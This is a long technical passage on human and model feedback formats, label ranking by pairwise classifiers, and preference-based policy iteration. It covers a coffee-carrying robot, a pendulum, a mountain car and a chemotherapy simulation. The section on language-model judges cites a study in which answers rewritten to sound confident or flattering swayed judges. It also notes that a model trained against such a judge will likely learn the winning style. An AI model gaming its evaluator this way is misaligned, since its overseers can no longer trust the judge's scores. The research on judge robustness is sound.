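Some evidence suggests that ratings are faster in robot training. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), White, Wu and colleagues asked 20 people to teach simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions in random order, one labelling single video clips as good or bad and the other choosing the better of two clips. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The system fitted a reward model to each person's answers and used it to train the robot.

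Participants took about 4.3 seconds to give a rating and 6.9 seconds to make a comparison. Watching the second clip accounts for one to two of the extra 2.6 seconds. In the running task, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to pairs of clips that looked very similar. Participants also found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, although they liked the two formats equally.

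For the same amount of human time, the robots trained on ratings did as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. This result is only suggestive because each task had just six or seven participants. Ratings had the clearest advantage among the three most successful participants in each task and in runs where one of the researchers gave the feedback.

The difference between these timings and those from Mechanical Turk can be explained by the fact that rough ratings are easier to give than precise ones. The Mechanical Turk workers had to estimate an area or count misspelled words, whereas the robot trainers only had to say "good" or "bad". In a separate test with one expert, White and colleagues found that three to seven rating levels worked better than two or eight. They suggest that people can attach a clear meaning to a few levels but struggle to use many consistently.

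A comparison can be worth the extra effort. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) note in *The Benefits of Diversity* that rating a video denying climate change as harmful and a climate scientist's talk as reliable takes little thought. Deciding which of two good explanations should get more viewers is harder, but the answer may be more useful to a system that has to recommend one of them.

The value of a comparison also depends on the pair. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, consider an employer who wants the best few of many applicants. With 100 applicants there are 4,950 possible pairs, and comparing two of the worst doesn't help find the best, however reliable the comparison is. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings give a rough picture with less effort. Once only strong candidates remain, comparisons are better at separating them, which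 is one reason to collect both ratings and comparisons.

A plain comparison doesn't record how good either option is or how much better one is than the other, however well the designer chooses the pairs. The designer can also ask judges for the size of the difference, for example by having them say whether one option is "slightly" or "much" better, or how much they would pay for the improvement.

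### People who gave both kinds of feedback

A study can show how the format changes one person's answers only if that person gives both ratings and comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, rate 50 paintings per type from 1 to 5 and also compare pairs of them, with ties allowed. The experts judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

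The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. This fits poorly with the idea that comparisons help mainly with things people can measure by eye, and the tag-line task on Mechanical Turk is weak evidence for that idea.

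The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, so the rankings from comparisons rest on far more data, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they used equal numbers of judgements. Ratings were still needed to tell what a score of 4 means, or whether a landscape was as good as a painting of flowers, because the experts only compared paintings of the same type. The ratings were usable for this at least for the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on.

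Ratings by non-experts vary more. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that the eight participants in a robot-training study used different numbers of rating levels and used them very unevenly. They also often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since a person can dislike a trajectory with a high return, but a learning algorithm can't distinguish such a preference from carelessness.

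### Language models as judges

Developers now often use language models in place of human judges to train and evaluate other models. A model can answer thousands of questions in both formats, so researchers have a lot of evidence about how its ratings differ from its comparisons.

Models have the same mismatch between formats as people. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes model judges that give answer x a lower score than answer y but choose x when comparing the two directly. Comparisons computed from a model's ratings can therefore differ from the ones it makes directly, so the argument from the data processing inequality fails here too.

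Two studies reach opposite conclusions about which format is better for models. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, once by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two. In a larger set of answers from the same source, the model used only about 20 different scores, so ties were common.

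| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The second row measures how much the judge helps in choosing the better answer. If choosing at random gives an average quality of 0.80 and a perfect choice gives 0.90, choosing by scores would give about 0.82 and choosing by comparisons about 0.86. The 7,000 pairs include 500 very easy ones, which raise the overall figures. The results are more informative for the 3,662 pairs that the model scored equally although the reference labels favoured one answer. When asked to compare the answers in these pairs, the model nearly always picked one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. This shows that it could tell apart answers it had scored equally.

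In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) favour scores over comparisons. They took pairs of answers that a model had already judged and rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The four models they tested switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when comparing the two answers directly, and 9% of the time when scoring each separately.

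A coarse scale might resist such tricks only because it is insensitive to all differences between answers, including differences in quality. To check, Tripathi and colleagues used answers that a program could grade by testing whether they followed three formatting instructions. Both scores and comparisons usually identified the better answer, so the scores did respond to quality in this test. When the researchers made the worse answer sound more confident, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if the worse answer broke only one or two of the instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before.

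The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. When two answers followed all the instructions equally well, the models in the second study gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A model that has to compare two answers will nearly always find some difference. The difference was usually real in Landesberg's data, while the matched answers differed only in style. Which format is better for a model judge depends on which of these cases is more common in the data, and on whether anyone would benefit from gaming the judge. A model trained against a judge that compares answers will probably learn whatever style wins.

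Model judges also react to the order of the options. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested four models on passages from search results, showed each pair in both orders, and counted a changed verdict as a tie. By that measure, the models' verdicts were ties on 24% to 45% of pairs, and the models treated unacceptable passages as equal to the best ones nearly a third of the time. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that even the best judges were right on only about 65% of pairs of code translations, and that verdicts often changed with the order. A low tie rate may therefore mean little if the judge saw each pair in only one order.

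### Signs of the wrong format

Some problems show up in the data early enough to change the question.

The easiest sign to spot is a cluster of scores at the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), model judges often gave the better of two answers more than 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly less. When they rated the same answer ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most common one, so random variation could easily exceed such a small gap. People's ratings cluster too. Fageot and colleagues warn that the best items on a rating site may all reach the maximum, a serious problem for a recommender that needs to order the top 1%. But equal scores can also be correct, as they were for the matched answers above. To find out, a researcher can ask judges to compare a sample of tied items directly, in both orders. If the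 judges consistently pick the same winners, and those winners don't simply sound more confident, the ratings are missing real differences and comparisons are worth collecting.

Drift in a judge's ratings is harder to see. A judge who gives the robot a 7 for a spill early in the session may give the same spill a 5 an hour later, after seeing the robot do better. White and colleagues list tiredness and wandering attention among the open problems for rating-based training. Showing a few early clips again near the end reveals how far the scores have moved. Comparisons avoid the problem if the judge has become stricter about everything, because the same standard applies to both clips in a pair, but they don't help if the judge has stopped paying attention.

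Comparisons are less reliable when the options are close, because judges then choose almost at random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29 pairs) where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but because of this result the researchers left the "slightly better" pairs out of their later tests.

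Inconsistent judgments of close pairs matter more for some uses of comparisons than for others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the close pairs that dominate measures of inconsistency are often those that matter least for recovering the overall ranking. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal answers also does little harm. The greater danger is that a learner treats these choices as firm preferences and picks up whatever trivial feature tipped them. If most pairs in a dataset are this close, letting judges answer "about the same" or going back to a rough rating is better than paying for more comparisons.

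## From pairwise comparisons to a ranking of labels

A set of comparisons covers only the states and options that someone judged. The coffee robot will encounter new states, and in each one it needs to rank all four ways of carrying the cup, which is a label ranking problem.

Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2008), in *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*, solve it in two steps. They train a separate classifier for each pair of labels, then combine the classifiers' predictions into a ranking, a method they call ranking by pairwise comparison. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier presented an early version in *Pairwise Preference Learning and Ranking*, where the task, much like the robot's, was to predict how an agent would rank its actions in an uncertain environment.

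### One classifier for each pair

Each training example has the form (x, yᵢ ≻ yⱼ), where x is a state and yᵢ ≻ yⱼ is one comparison that holds in that state. Suppose the robot's owner has made six comparisons in four states.

| State | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Wet floor, full cup | a ≻ b, c ≻ b |
| Wet floor, half-full cup | a ≻ b |
| Dry floor, full cup | c ≻ a |
| Dry floor, half-full cup | b ≻ a, b ≻ c |

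With k labels there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the robot needs six classifiers for its four labels. Each classifier learns only from comparisons of its own two labels. The a–b classifier gets three examples, which fit the rule that a is better on a wet floor and b on a dry one. The b–c classifier gets two examples, which don't show whether the floor or the amount of coffee made the difference. The three classifiers that involve d get no examples, so the robot can't rank d until the owner has compared it with another label.

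The owner never has to rank all four ways in a state, and a few contradictory answers do little harm. Any classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1 will work, such as a decision tree or logistic regression. The classifier for labels i and j outputs fᵢⱼ in the current state. A value near 1 indicates a preference for i and a value near 0 a preference for j, so fⱼᵢ = 1 − fᵢⱼ.

### Adding up the votes

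Suppose the owner has since made many more comparisons, and the robot meets a damp floor with a half-full cup. The six classifiers give f_ab = f_ac = f_ad = 0.6, f_bc = f_bd = 0.9 and f_cd = 0.7. Hüllermeier and colleagues treat each output as a vote that the two labels share, and sort the labels by their totals:

F(i) = Σ fᵢⱼ, summed over all labels j other than i

| | against a | against b | against c | against d | Weighted votes F | Wins |
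|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3 |
| **b** | 0.4 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2 |
| **c** | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1 |
| **d** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – | 0.8 | 0 |

Weighted voting gives the order b, a, c, d, even though a beats every other label. The last column counts wins instead, with one whole vote per comparison for the label the classifier favours, and gives the order a, b, c, d. *A Structured Prediction Approach for Label Ranking* (2018) describes pairwise label ranking in this simpler form. *Self-Supervised Damage-Avoiding Manipulation Strategy Optimization via Mental Simulation* (2017), which applies the method to robots that handle objects, allows either kind of vote.

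The same disagreement has a long history in the theory of elections. If the probabilities are the shares of voters who rank one candidate above another, weighted voting is the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter places lower. The Borda count can fail to elect a candidate who would beat every rival head to head. Many people consider that a defect in elections, but whether it is one in label ranking depends on what the ranking is for.

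### Two orders for two questions

The six numbers could arise, for example, if the owner had these true rankings in ten states like this one:

| True ranking | Occasions out of 10 |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 3 |
| a, b, d, c | 2 |
| a, c, d, b | 1 |
| b, c, d, a | 3 |
| b, d, c, a | 1 |

These rankings reproduce all six probabilities. For example, b is above c on nine occasions. Option a is the best on six occasions and the worst on the other four, while b is first or second on nine. Ranking a at the top is therefore right more often, but when it is wrong, a is the worst option.

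Two standard measures of a predicted ranking treat such mistakes differently. Spearman's coefficient uses the squared differences between predicted and true positions, and Kendall's tau uses the number of pairs in the wrong order, D:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (difference in position)² / (k(k² − 1))

τ = 1 − 4D / (k(k − 1))

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ both equal 1 for a perfect prediction and −1 for a completely reversed one. Suppose the robot predicts b, a, c, d and the truth is b, c, d, a. Option a is two places off, and c and d are one place off each, so the squared differences add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Two pairs are in the wrong order (a and c, a and d), so τ = 1 − 8/12 ≈ 0.33.

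Averaging over the ten occasions gives each order one kind of victory.

| | b, a, c, d | a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error in positions | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Average Spearman's coefficient | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Average number of pairs in the right order, out of 6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Average Kendall's tau | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that weighted voting gives the smallest expected squared error in label positions if each fᵢⱼ is the true probability that label i ranks above label j.

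The proof starts with a label's position, which is 1 plus the number of labels above it. Its expected position is therefore 1 plus the sum of the probabilities fⱼᵢ, which equals k − F(i). In the example, the expected positions are 2.2 for a, 1.8 for b, 2.8 for c and 3.2 for d. If the robot puts a label in position p, its expected squared error is the variance of the label's true position plus the squared distance from p to the expected position. The variances add up to 3.84 whatever order the robot chooses, so the best order is the one with the smallest total squared distance. That is the order of expected position, which is also the order of the labels' votes. The squared distances add up to 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.64 = 1.36 for b, a, c, d and to 2.16 for a, b, c, d. Adding 3.84 gives the 5.2 and 6.0 in the table.

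The expected number of pairs in the right order is a simpler measure, the sum of fᵢⱼ over every pair with i placed above j. The two orders differ only in the pair a and b, which adds 0.6 if a comes first and 0.4 if b does. No order can score higher than 4.3, because a, b, c, d scores that by including the larger number from every pair. A designer who switches between the two measures can therefore keep the same six classifiers and change only how their votes are combined.

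Squared error treats positions in the ranking as equally spaced, so the step from first to second counts as much as the step from third to fourth. Pairwise comparisons contain no information about the size of those steps. Kendall's tau avoids that assumption but counts a mistake at the bottom of the ranking as heavily as one at the top. *Preference rules for label ranking* (2019) mentions weighted coefficients for cases where the top matters more, and a version of Kendall's tau that allows ties.

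A robot that will carry out only the first action in its ranking might need neither measure, only the label most likely to be the best. In the ten rankings that label is a, which comes first in 60% of them, against 40% for b. But pairwise probabilities don't generally determine how often a label comes first. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three labels. Every pairwise probability can be 0.5 when each label is first a third of the time, and also when two of them are first 5 times in 12 each and the third only 2 times in 12.

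### When the probabilities are wrong

The theorem assumes perfect probabilities, which Hüllermeier and colleagues admit is a strong condition. Many classifiers pick the more likely winner well but estimate its probability poorly. Suppose the robot's classifiers are overconfident, and output 0.8 instead of 0.6, 0.85 instead of 0.7 and 0.95 instead of 0.9. They still pick the same label in every pair, so counting wins gives the same order. But the weighted votes become 2.4 for a and 2.1 for b, which moves a into first place. In the extreme case, where classifiers output only 0 or 1, weighted voting is the same as counting wins.

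Thies and colleagues tested how far real label rankers meet the condition. When a ranker that is calibrated on pairs gives one label a 70% chance of beating another, the first label ranks higher 70% of the time. On two real-world datasets, of film and political preferences, ranking by pairwise comparison was the best calibrated on pairs of the methods they tried. Two widely used statistical models of whole rankings were generally poorly calibrated. This supports the use of weighted voting with pairwise classifiers, though even the best method tested may not give exact probabilities. A designer can run the same check on held-out comparisons.

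### Cycles among the predictions

In the example, the six predictions are consistent with a single order, even though weighted voting doesn't produce it. Because each classifier learns separately, three of them could instead predict a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a.

Some cycles are plain errors. For any mixture of rankings, Hüllermeier and colleagues show that the true probabilities satisfy

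P(a ≻ c) ≥ P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) − 1

If a beats b 90% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, then a must beat c at least 80% of the time. A prediction of 0.3 for a over c would mean that at least one of the three classifiers is wrong. Hüllermeier and colleagues report that such violations were uncommon in their experience and suggest, as a possible improvement, correcting the predictions to remove them.

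The inequality allows milder cycles, which can arise from pooled judges or from preferences that are themselves circular. With f_ab = 0.6, f_bc = 0.7 and f_ca = 0.65, each label wins once, so counting wins doesn't rank them. Weighted voting puts b first with 1.1 votes but leaves a and c tied at 0.95. The order with the highest expected agreement is b, c, a, at 0.7 + 0.65 + 0.4 = 1.75 pairs out of 3. It contradicts only the weakest of the three predictions, a over b.

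With three labels in a cycle, finding that order means reversing the prediction with the smallest margin. With many labels, one prediction can belong to many cycles, and reversing a fairly strong one may break several at once, so the cycles can't be resolved one at a time. If each pair has an arrow from winner to loser, weighted by the margin, the task is to find the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal leaves no cycles. Twenty labels have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and the problem is NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to solve it in time that grows only as a power of the number of labels, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

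Finding a best order is hard even when the probabilities come from only three rankings. With two, either ranking is already a best order. The three-ranking case had been an open question for 25 years when Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, proved it hard using a construction that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found in July 2026. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the same result.

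Madarasi also uses the classical result that if more than two thirds of the rankings agree on the order of each pair, there are no cycles and the best order is quick to find. The inequality above explains why. If a beats b in more than two thirds of the rankings, and b beats c in more than two thirds, then a beats c in more than one third. So c can't beat a in more than two thirds, and since one of them must beat the other by that margin, a beats c. This guarantee doesn't hold for separately trained classifiers, because their outputs can violate the inequality.

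In practice the difficulty is often smaller than it sounds, since many label ranking problems have only a handful of labels. A computer can try all 24 orders of the robot's four actions at once. For larger sets there are several ways round the problem:

- **Weighted voting.** Sorting by votes is fast and ignores cycles. Hüllermeier and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting order has at most five times as many expected disagreements as the best one. The guarantee is loose, and the actual loss can be far smaller. In the four-option example it is 1.9 disagreements against 1.7.
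- **Ranked Pairs.** This voting method, which *$p$-orderings* (2025) reviews, removes weak links from cycles. It accepts the predictions from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. In the three-label cycle it accepts b over c and c over a, skips a over b, and so finds the best order. With overlapping cycles it may miss it.
- **Approximation algorithms.** These search for an order that is provably close to the best, at the price of more computation than a simple sort.

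### Training, storage and prediction

The number of classifiers grows with the square of the number of labels, k, but the work of training them need not, because each comparison goes to only one classifier. If there are n training states with an average of d comparisons each, the classifiers have n × d examples in total, however many labels there are. d grows with the square of k if the owner ranks all the labels in every state, but doesn't depend on k if the owner makes only one or two comparisons per state.

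Splitting the data also saves time when training time grows faster than the number of examples. Suppose it grows with the square of that number, and the owner has ranked all four ways in 1,000 states. Six classifiers with 1,000 examples each take 6 × 1,000² = 6 million units of time. One classifier trained on all 6,000 comparisons would take 6,000² = 36 million.

Storage is the harder limit, because a hundred labels need 4,950 classifiers and a thousand need 499,500. Fürnkranz and colleagues call memory the main obstacle to using the method on large problems, and they advise against using it for agents with very many actions. Others have applied the method with up to 1,000 labels.

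Running every classifier would also make prediction slow, but an agent that needs only the top label can skip most of them. The algorithm in Park and Fürnkranz's *Efficient Pairwise Classification* (2007) keeps a running total of the votes each label has failed to win, called its loss. It repeatedly compares the label with the smallest loss to the next-best label it hasn't yet been compared with. Losses never decrease, so once the label with the smallest loss has been compared with all the others, no other label can overtake it. The algorithm then stops, with the same winner that full weighted voting would give.

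With four labels, the algorithm can skip few queries. After every comparison except a against d, b has been compared with all the other labels and has lost 0.8 votes. Label a has also lost 0.8 already, and its total cannot fall, so the last query is unnecessary. The algorithm can skip more queries as the number of labels grows. On a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, it needed 42 to 48 queries on average, out of a possible 325.

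The savings also depend on how accurate the classifiers are. Park and Fürnkranz simulated 100 labels with a true order and let the classifiers give the wrong answer at random.

| Wrong answers | Average queries, out of 4,950 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 190 |
| 5% | 530 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 20% | 1,684 |
| 50% | 3,772 |

In *Efficient Voting Prediction for Pairwise Multilabel Classification*, Loza Mencía, Park and Fürnkranz (2010) summarize the number of queries needed in practice as k log k for k labels. For 100 labels that is about 460, using natural logarithms. The simulation matches this figure only if fewer than one answer in twenty is wrong. The worst case still requires comparing all the pairs. An agent that needs the complete ranking can't stop so early, but Park and Fürnkranz report good approximations from a scheme modelled on Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which each player meets only some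 of the others.

### One score for each label instead

Instead of comparing labels in pairs, the robot can learn a utility function for each label and sort the labels by their scores. It would have four functions, u_a(x) to u_d(x), each giving the value of one way of carrying the cup in state x. These functions can still be learned from comparisons alone. The constraint classification algorithm takes c ≻ₓ b to require u_c(x) > u_b(x). If the current scores violate this requirement, the step-by-step version of the algorithm adjusts the weights in u_c to raise c's score in that state and the weights in u_b to lower b's score.

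This route needs k functions instead of k(k − 1)/2 classifiers, and it can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order. But scores are less flexible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which derives each pairwise probability from two scores, the odds multiply along a chain. In the four-option example, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for a over b and 9 to 1 for b over c, so the model would require odds of 13.5 to 1 for a over c. That is a probability of 93%, but the classifier predicted 60%, so no set of four scores can reproduce all six predictions in this model. Thies and colleagues saw the practical effect when they fitted one score per label to the outputs of pairwise classifiers that were well calibrated on pairs, and found that the fitted scores were not well calibrated.

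Hüllermeier and colleagues compared the two routes on ten datasets, using linear models throughout. The table covers three of them and includes the step-by-step version of constraint classification and a second scoring method, the log-linear model.

| | Pairwise classifiers | Constraint classification | Log-linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, wine (3 labels) | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
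| Kendall's tau, vowels (11 labels) | 0.647 | 0.623 | 0.601 |
| Kendall's tau, yeast genes (11 labels) | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.132 |
| Training time, vowels | 0.9 s | 12.5 s | 36.1 s |
| Training time, yeast genes | 11.0 s | 343.5 s | 61.8 s |
| Prediction time, yeast genes | 0.091 s | 0.001 s | 0.010 s |

Over all ten datasets, the pairwise method and constraint classification were about equally accurate, and the pairwise method usually trained much faster. There are two reasons for some caution about the accuracy figures. First, five of the datasets, including wine and vowels, had no real rankings, so Hüllermeier and colleagues generated them by sorting the labels by another classifier's probabilities. Second, no method scored above 0.34 on the other five, which had real rankings of the times at which yeast genes were most active.

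Hüllermeier and colleagues also tested the methods after deleting a growing share of the labels from the training rankings. This test is more relevant to the robot, whose owner will compare only a few pairs. All the methods lost little accuracy, but the pairwise one lost slightly more than the two scoring methods. They suggest that its many separate classifiers help when there is plenty of data but are a drawback when there is little. A comparison of a with b does not train the pairwise method's b–c classifier, but in a scoring method it changes the score of b, which affects every comparison that involves b.

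Another advantage of pairwise predictions is that they can leave a pair of labels unranked when the two are not comparable, whereas scores always put the labels in a total order. Keeping such pairs unranked requires a second step other than adding up votes, which also produces a total order.

### Data that only mark the right labels

Pairwise label ranking developed from ordinary classification. A photo labelled "cat" ranks cat above dog, fox and horse, so it is used to train the cat–dog, cat–fox and cat–horse classifiers, but not the dog–fox, dog–horse and fox–horse classifiers.

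When the system has to label a new photo of a cat, all six classifiers vote, including the three that were never trained on cats. Those three can't change the top label if the other three are right, because "cat" then gets 3 votes and no other label can get more than 2. Loza Mencía and colleagues show that, under the same condition, when several labels are correct, each gets more votes than any incorrect one. If m of the k labels are correct, each of them beats all k − m incorrect ones, while an incorrect label can beat at most the k − m − 1 other incorrect ones.

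The usual alternative to the pairwise approach trains one classifier per label to separate it from all the rest. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe the pairwise approach as typically more accurate, since telling cats from dogs is easier than telling cats from everything else. They also cite a study that found the alternative equally good when carefully tuned, at least for one type of classifier.

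Suppose a new photo shows a cat and a dog, and the system uses votes to rank the labels cat, dog, fox, horse. The ranking is right, but it doesn't show that only the first two labels are correct. *Multilabel Classification via Calibrated Label Ranking* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2008) attributes this problem to a ranking's lack of a natural zero point, and adds an artificial label to serve as one. In the training data, the artificial label ranks below every correct label and above every incorrect one. For the new photo, the votes might then be cat 4, dog 3, artificial label 2, fox 1 and horse 0, and the system returns the labels above the artificial one, cat and dog.

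The classifiers that compare "cat" with the artificial label are trained on whether each photo shows a cat, which is a judgement of one label by itself. The zero point therefore comes from absolute feedback, even though the system treats it as another comparison. The robot could do the same by adding "leave the cup on the counter" as a fifth label. If the owner sometimes judges a way of carrying the cup to be worse than leaving it there, the robot can learn when even its best way of carrying it isn't good enough.

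## Improving a policy by ranking its actions

So far, the robot's owner has judged each way of carrying the cup on its own. In a longer task, how good an action is depends largely on what follows it. A detour round a wet patch takes extra time but may prevent a spill ten steps later, so anyone comparing two actions has to consider the rest of the run. Fürnkranz and colleagues get such comparisons by simulation and use them to train a label ranker. The ranker then serves as the policy, and the agent takes the top-ranked action in each state.

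Many reinforcement learning agents store a value Q(s, a) for every action, which is more than they need to choose well. Others use a classifier that picks the best action for each state but does not identify the second-best. Ranking the actions is a compromise that requires no value estimates but still shows which alternatives are worth exploring.

### Approximate policy iteration

The method builds on one that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003. Its starting point, as *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) explains, is that any policy without randomness can be seen as a classifier, with states as the examples and actions as the class labels. An ordinary classification algorithm can therefore learn a policy if it has examples of good actions, and simulation can supply them:

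1. Choose a sample of states.
2. In each state, simulate every action. One simulation, called a roll-out, takes the action once, follows the current policy for the remaining steps, and adds up the discounted rewards. The average over many roll-outs estimates Q(s, a).
3. If one action is significantly better than all the others, add the state and that action to the training set. Otherwise, discard the state.
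4. Train a classifier on the training set. This classifier is the new policy.
5. Repeat with the new policy until it is good enough or stops improving.

The first policy acts at random. Each new policy tends to be better because it switches to actions that did well when the agent followed the old policy for the rest of the run. Each new policy also needs new roll-outs, because an action's value depends on what the agent does next. For example, a robot that moves at random will spill the coffee whichever grip it chose, so the choice of grip starts to matter only once the robot can walk.

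The third step wastes many roll-outs. If two actions are equally good and far better than the rest, no number of roll-outs will reliably separate them, so the classifier learns nothing from that state.

### Keeping every clear comparison

Fürnkranz and colleagues' version, preference-based approximate policy iteration, uses the same roll-outs but keeps more of the information from them. For every pair of actions in a state, it records a comparison if one action is significantly better than the other. It then trains a label ranker on all these comparisons, using the pairwise classifiers and weighted voting described earlier.

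Suppose the robot has simulated its four ways of carrying the cup in one state, with these results:

| Way | Average return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| c | 8.3 | 7.5 to 9.1 |
| a | 7.7 | 6.9 to 8.5 |
| b | 6.6 | 5.8 to 7.4 |
| d | 5.9 | 5.1 to 6.7 |

The intervals for c and a overlap, so there is no clear best action and the classifier gets no example. But the whole interval for c lies above those for b and d, and the whole interval for a lies above the one for d. The ranker therefore gets three comparisons: c ≻ b, c ≻ d and a ≻ d. The last is useful even if a is not the best action, because it helps the ranker place d lower.

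### The pendulum and the mountain car

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this on two standard control problems. In the inverted pendulum, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and a policy was sufficient if it did so for more than 1,000 steps. In the mountain car, a car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a steep valley, and a policy was sufficient if it got out in fewer than 75 steps.

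Both problems normally have three actions: left, right and neutral. The researchers added intermediate strengths to make versions with 5, 9 and 17 actions. Neighbouring strengths have almost the same effect, so the more actions there are, the less often one is clearly best.

They compared three methods that differ only in the training examples they keep:

- **Classifier:** one example from each state with a clear best action.
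- **Ranker, best action only:** the same states, with each example rewritten as comparisons between the best action and every other action.
- **Ranker, all clear comparisons:** the preference-based method.

Each method was tested with five numbers of sampled states, five limits on the number of roll-outs (both from 10 to 200), and three significance levels. Each of the 75 combinations was run ten times.

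The table gives the average share of sampled states that each approach could use and the share of all possible comparisons it obtained. The classifier's figures also apply approximately to the ranker that used only the best action.

| Problem and number of actions | States, classifier | Comparisons, classifier | States, preference-based | Comparisons, preference-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 3 | 59% | 39% | 74% | 63% |
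| Pendulum, 5 | 40% | 16% | 76% | 58% |
| Pendulum, 9 | 27% | 6% | 78% | 54% |
| Mountain car, 3 | 32% | 21% | 45% | 35% |
| Mountain car, 5 | 23% | 9% | 51% | 31% |
| Mountain car, 9 | 15% | 3% | 54% | 28% |

For the pendulum, one action is clearly best in 27% of states. Nine actions form 36 pairs, and a clear best action settles only the 8 pairs that include it, or 22%. The classifier therefore gets about 6% of the comparisons (27% of 22%).

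The extra comparisons improved the policies. As the number of actions grew, the preference-based method found a sufficient policy in a larger share of runs than the classifier or the ranker that used only the best action, and it typically needed fewer simulated actions to do so. Its highest success rate stayed about the same, while theirs fell. Since the ranker that used only the best action also declined, the advantage came from the additional comparisons and not from the ranker itself.

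The success rate pools all 75 settings, including those with very few states and roll-outs, so it partly measures how well a method works with little data. The classifier was also a slightly weakened version of Lagoudakis and Parr's original, which could learn that an action was clearly not the best even in a state where no action was clearly the best.

A more basic limitation is that every comparison in this experiment came from numerical rewards. The researchers needed those rewards to include the classifier, so the results are about using numerical feedback efficiently, not doing without it.

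### Trying only two actions in each state

The preference-based method can also learn from a state in which it has simulated only two actions. Two generally aren't enough for the classifier, because an action that does better than one other isn't necessarily the best of all five.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tried this on the pendulum, picking two of the five actions at random in each state. The two-action version visited either the same number of states as the full method, 2.5 times as many (to match the number of actions tried), or ten times as many (to match the number of possible comparisons).

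Trying all five actions in a state and trying only two gave no clear difference in results when the number of comparisons was the same. For the same amount of simulation, trying all five worked better. Five sets of roll-outs can provide ten comparisons in one state, whereas ten comparisons in ten different states need twenty sets.

With a simulator, it therefore makes sense to try every action. If a person judges each pair, most of the effort goes into the comparisons, and spreading them over many states should do little harm.

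### Chemotherapy without a reward

The second experiment used no reward at all. It returned to the simulated chemotherapy trial for which Zhao et al. had chosen rewards such as −60 for a death. In the simulation, a patient has a tumour size Y and a toxicity X, which measures the harm done by the treatment. Each month the doctor chooses a dose D between 0 and 1, and both quantities change:

change in Y = 0.15 · max(X, X₀) − 1.2 (D − 0.5), as long as Y is above 0

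change in X = 0.1 · max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 (D − 0.5)

X₀ and Y₀ are the starting values. A tumour that reaches zero doesn't come back. The risk of death at any moment depends only on the sum Y + X.

For a patient with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, a month on the highest dose, 1.0, shrinks the tumour to 0.975 and raises the toxicity to 1.25. After a month on the lowest dose, 0.1, the tumour has grown to 2.055 and the toxicity has dropped to 0.17. The sum is 2.225 in both cases, so the dose makes no difference to the risk of death in the first month. The dose matters later, for example because a doctor who has eliminated the tumour can lower the dose without letting it regrow. The learner therefore has to simulate the rest of the treatment to compare two doses.

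Fürnkranz and colleagues compared two simulated treatments by three rules:

- If the patient survives one treatment and dies under the other, survival is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the treatments are not comparable.
- If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both highest toxicity and final tumour size, and better on at least one. Otherwise they are equal or not comparable.

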